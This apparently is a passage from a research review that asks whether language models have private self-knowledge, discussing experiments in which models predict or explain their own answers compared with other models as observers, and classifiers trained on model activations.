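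A model may have this small advantage because it can draw on the chain of thought it wrote before answering, which no other model saw. This can't explain the advantage of the Gemma models, which don't write one, though their advantage falls to 0.8 points when the comparison includes the weakest of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an advantage of 3.4 points with its reasoning turned off and 4.9 to 6.5 points with it on. GPT-5.2's advantage was largest with reasoning off, at 8.9 points, but that figure is very uncertain. The raw chains of thought from the Qwen models helped predictors less than the finished explanations did, perhaps because the chains were more than five times as long.

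However, the researchers varied whether a model gave its explanation before or after its answer. An explanation that comes first works like a chain of thought and may help determine the answer. If it does, it would describe the model's reasons better than another model's explanation would. Repeating the comparison with only explanations written after the answer would rule out this possibility.

A bigger problem is that the other models were explaining their own answers, which happened to match the first model's, rather than explaining the first model. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave their job. GPT-5.2 emphasized how recently the employee had joined, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a second employee, who had more education and had been at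 the company longer. All five predictors guessed GPT-5.2's answer about the second employee correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from Claude's.

Claude's explanation may have been a good account of Claude. The example shows that GPT-5.2 has its own view of why people quit, applies it fairly consistently, and can state it. This counts against the idea that all models recite one shared theory. But GPT-5.2 could have stated the same view before it read about either employee, just as a stockbroker can know in advance which indicators he trusts. A fairer observer would study a few hundred of GPT-5.2's predictions about other employees before explaining this one, much as Morris and colleagues' observers studied a hundred of someone's choices of homes.

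Weak comparison models can't explain the advantage, because the researchers used strong ones and got similar results for most families when they included every model. But they deliberately excluded each model's relatives, which the grammar study suggests would be the hardest observers to beat. If GPT-5 mini could explain GPT-5.2's answers as well as GPT-5.2 does, the advantage would come from tendencies the two models share.

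### Why the task matters

Other studies from 2026 make it clearer when a model should be expected to know more about itself than an observer does. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested ten or so models without training them to predict themselves and without letting them reason in writing when they did so. There were four tasks:

- The model predicted a particular word of its response to a prompt, anywhere from the first to the tenth.
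- It predicted how it would resolve an ethical dilemma if it could reason first.
- Given one of its responses, it identified which of five similar questions had produced it.
- It wrote ten indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model had to guess the word.

On average, models did significantly better with their own behavior than other models did (p = .02). This seems to conflict with the poor results of Binder and colleagues' untrained models, but the tasks varied. In the clue game, nearly every model scored above 90%, and copies of a model would do well together simply because they associate the same words, which doesn't require much self-knowledge. None of the comparisons controlled for similarity as the grammar study did.

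The dilemmas came closer to testing self-knowledge. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 what it would decide after reasoning, its predictions were closer to its eventual decisions than its immediate answers were. It may have known how its reasoning would turn out, or the question may have led it to consider the dilemma more carefully, which would bring its answer closer to a reasoned one without any self-knowledge. Some evidence for the second explanation comes from a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. When asked to predict its decision, it spread its attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma, and this accounted for about a quarter of the change in its answer.

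In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) studied models' activations instead of asking the models about themselves, which avoided the problem of how a model interprets such a question. They recorded the activations of three models as they read factual and mathematical questions, then trained simple classifiers to predict from these activations whether a particular model would answer correctly. If a model has private information about what it knows, its own activations should predict whether it answers correctly better than another model's activations do.

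At first, a model's own activations mostly predicted its mistakes no better than another model's did. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a sign that one model would fail was usually a sign that the others would too. The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions, across every model and dataset, but still had none for mathematical ones.

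The size of the advantage is hard to interpret because this selection works against the observer. A classifier that had learned to treat Gemma's success as a sign of Llama's would be wrong on exactly these questions. But Gemma's activations could cause these errors only if they contained information about Gemma's own success, so the result is still evidence that models have some private information.

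The difference between facts and mathematics makes sense. Whether Llama can name the director of an obscure film depends on what it happened to store in training, which the question doesn't reveal, while anyone who reads a math problem can largely see how hard it is. Llama's next word is also hard to infer from the prompt alone, and so, even more clearly, are preferences that researchers have assigned at random. A diagnosis based on standard risk factors is more like the math problem, which may be why other models' explanations do almost as well there.

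The private information also has to affect the model's answer. The classifiers read it directly from activations, which doesn't show that the models could have reported it. In the grammar study, the probabilities a model assigned to two sentences had little detectable effect on what it said about them, even though those probabilities are as private as any other information in the model.

Binder and colleagues also tested a question much closer to the ones Nisbett and Wilson asked. They trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. GPT-4o, trained to predict the same behavior in Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. Llama had been far better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's next word, but it was no better at predicting whether the user's question would change Llama's answer.
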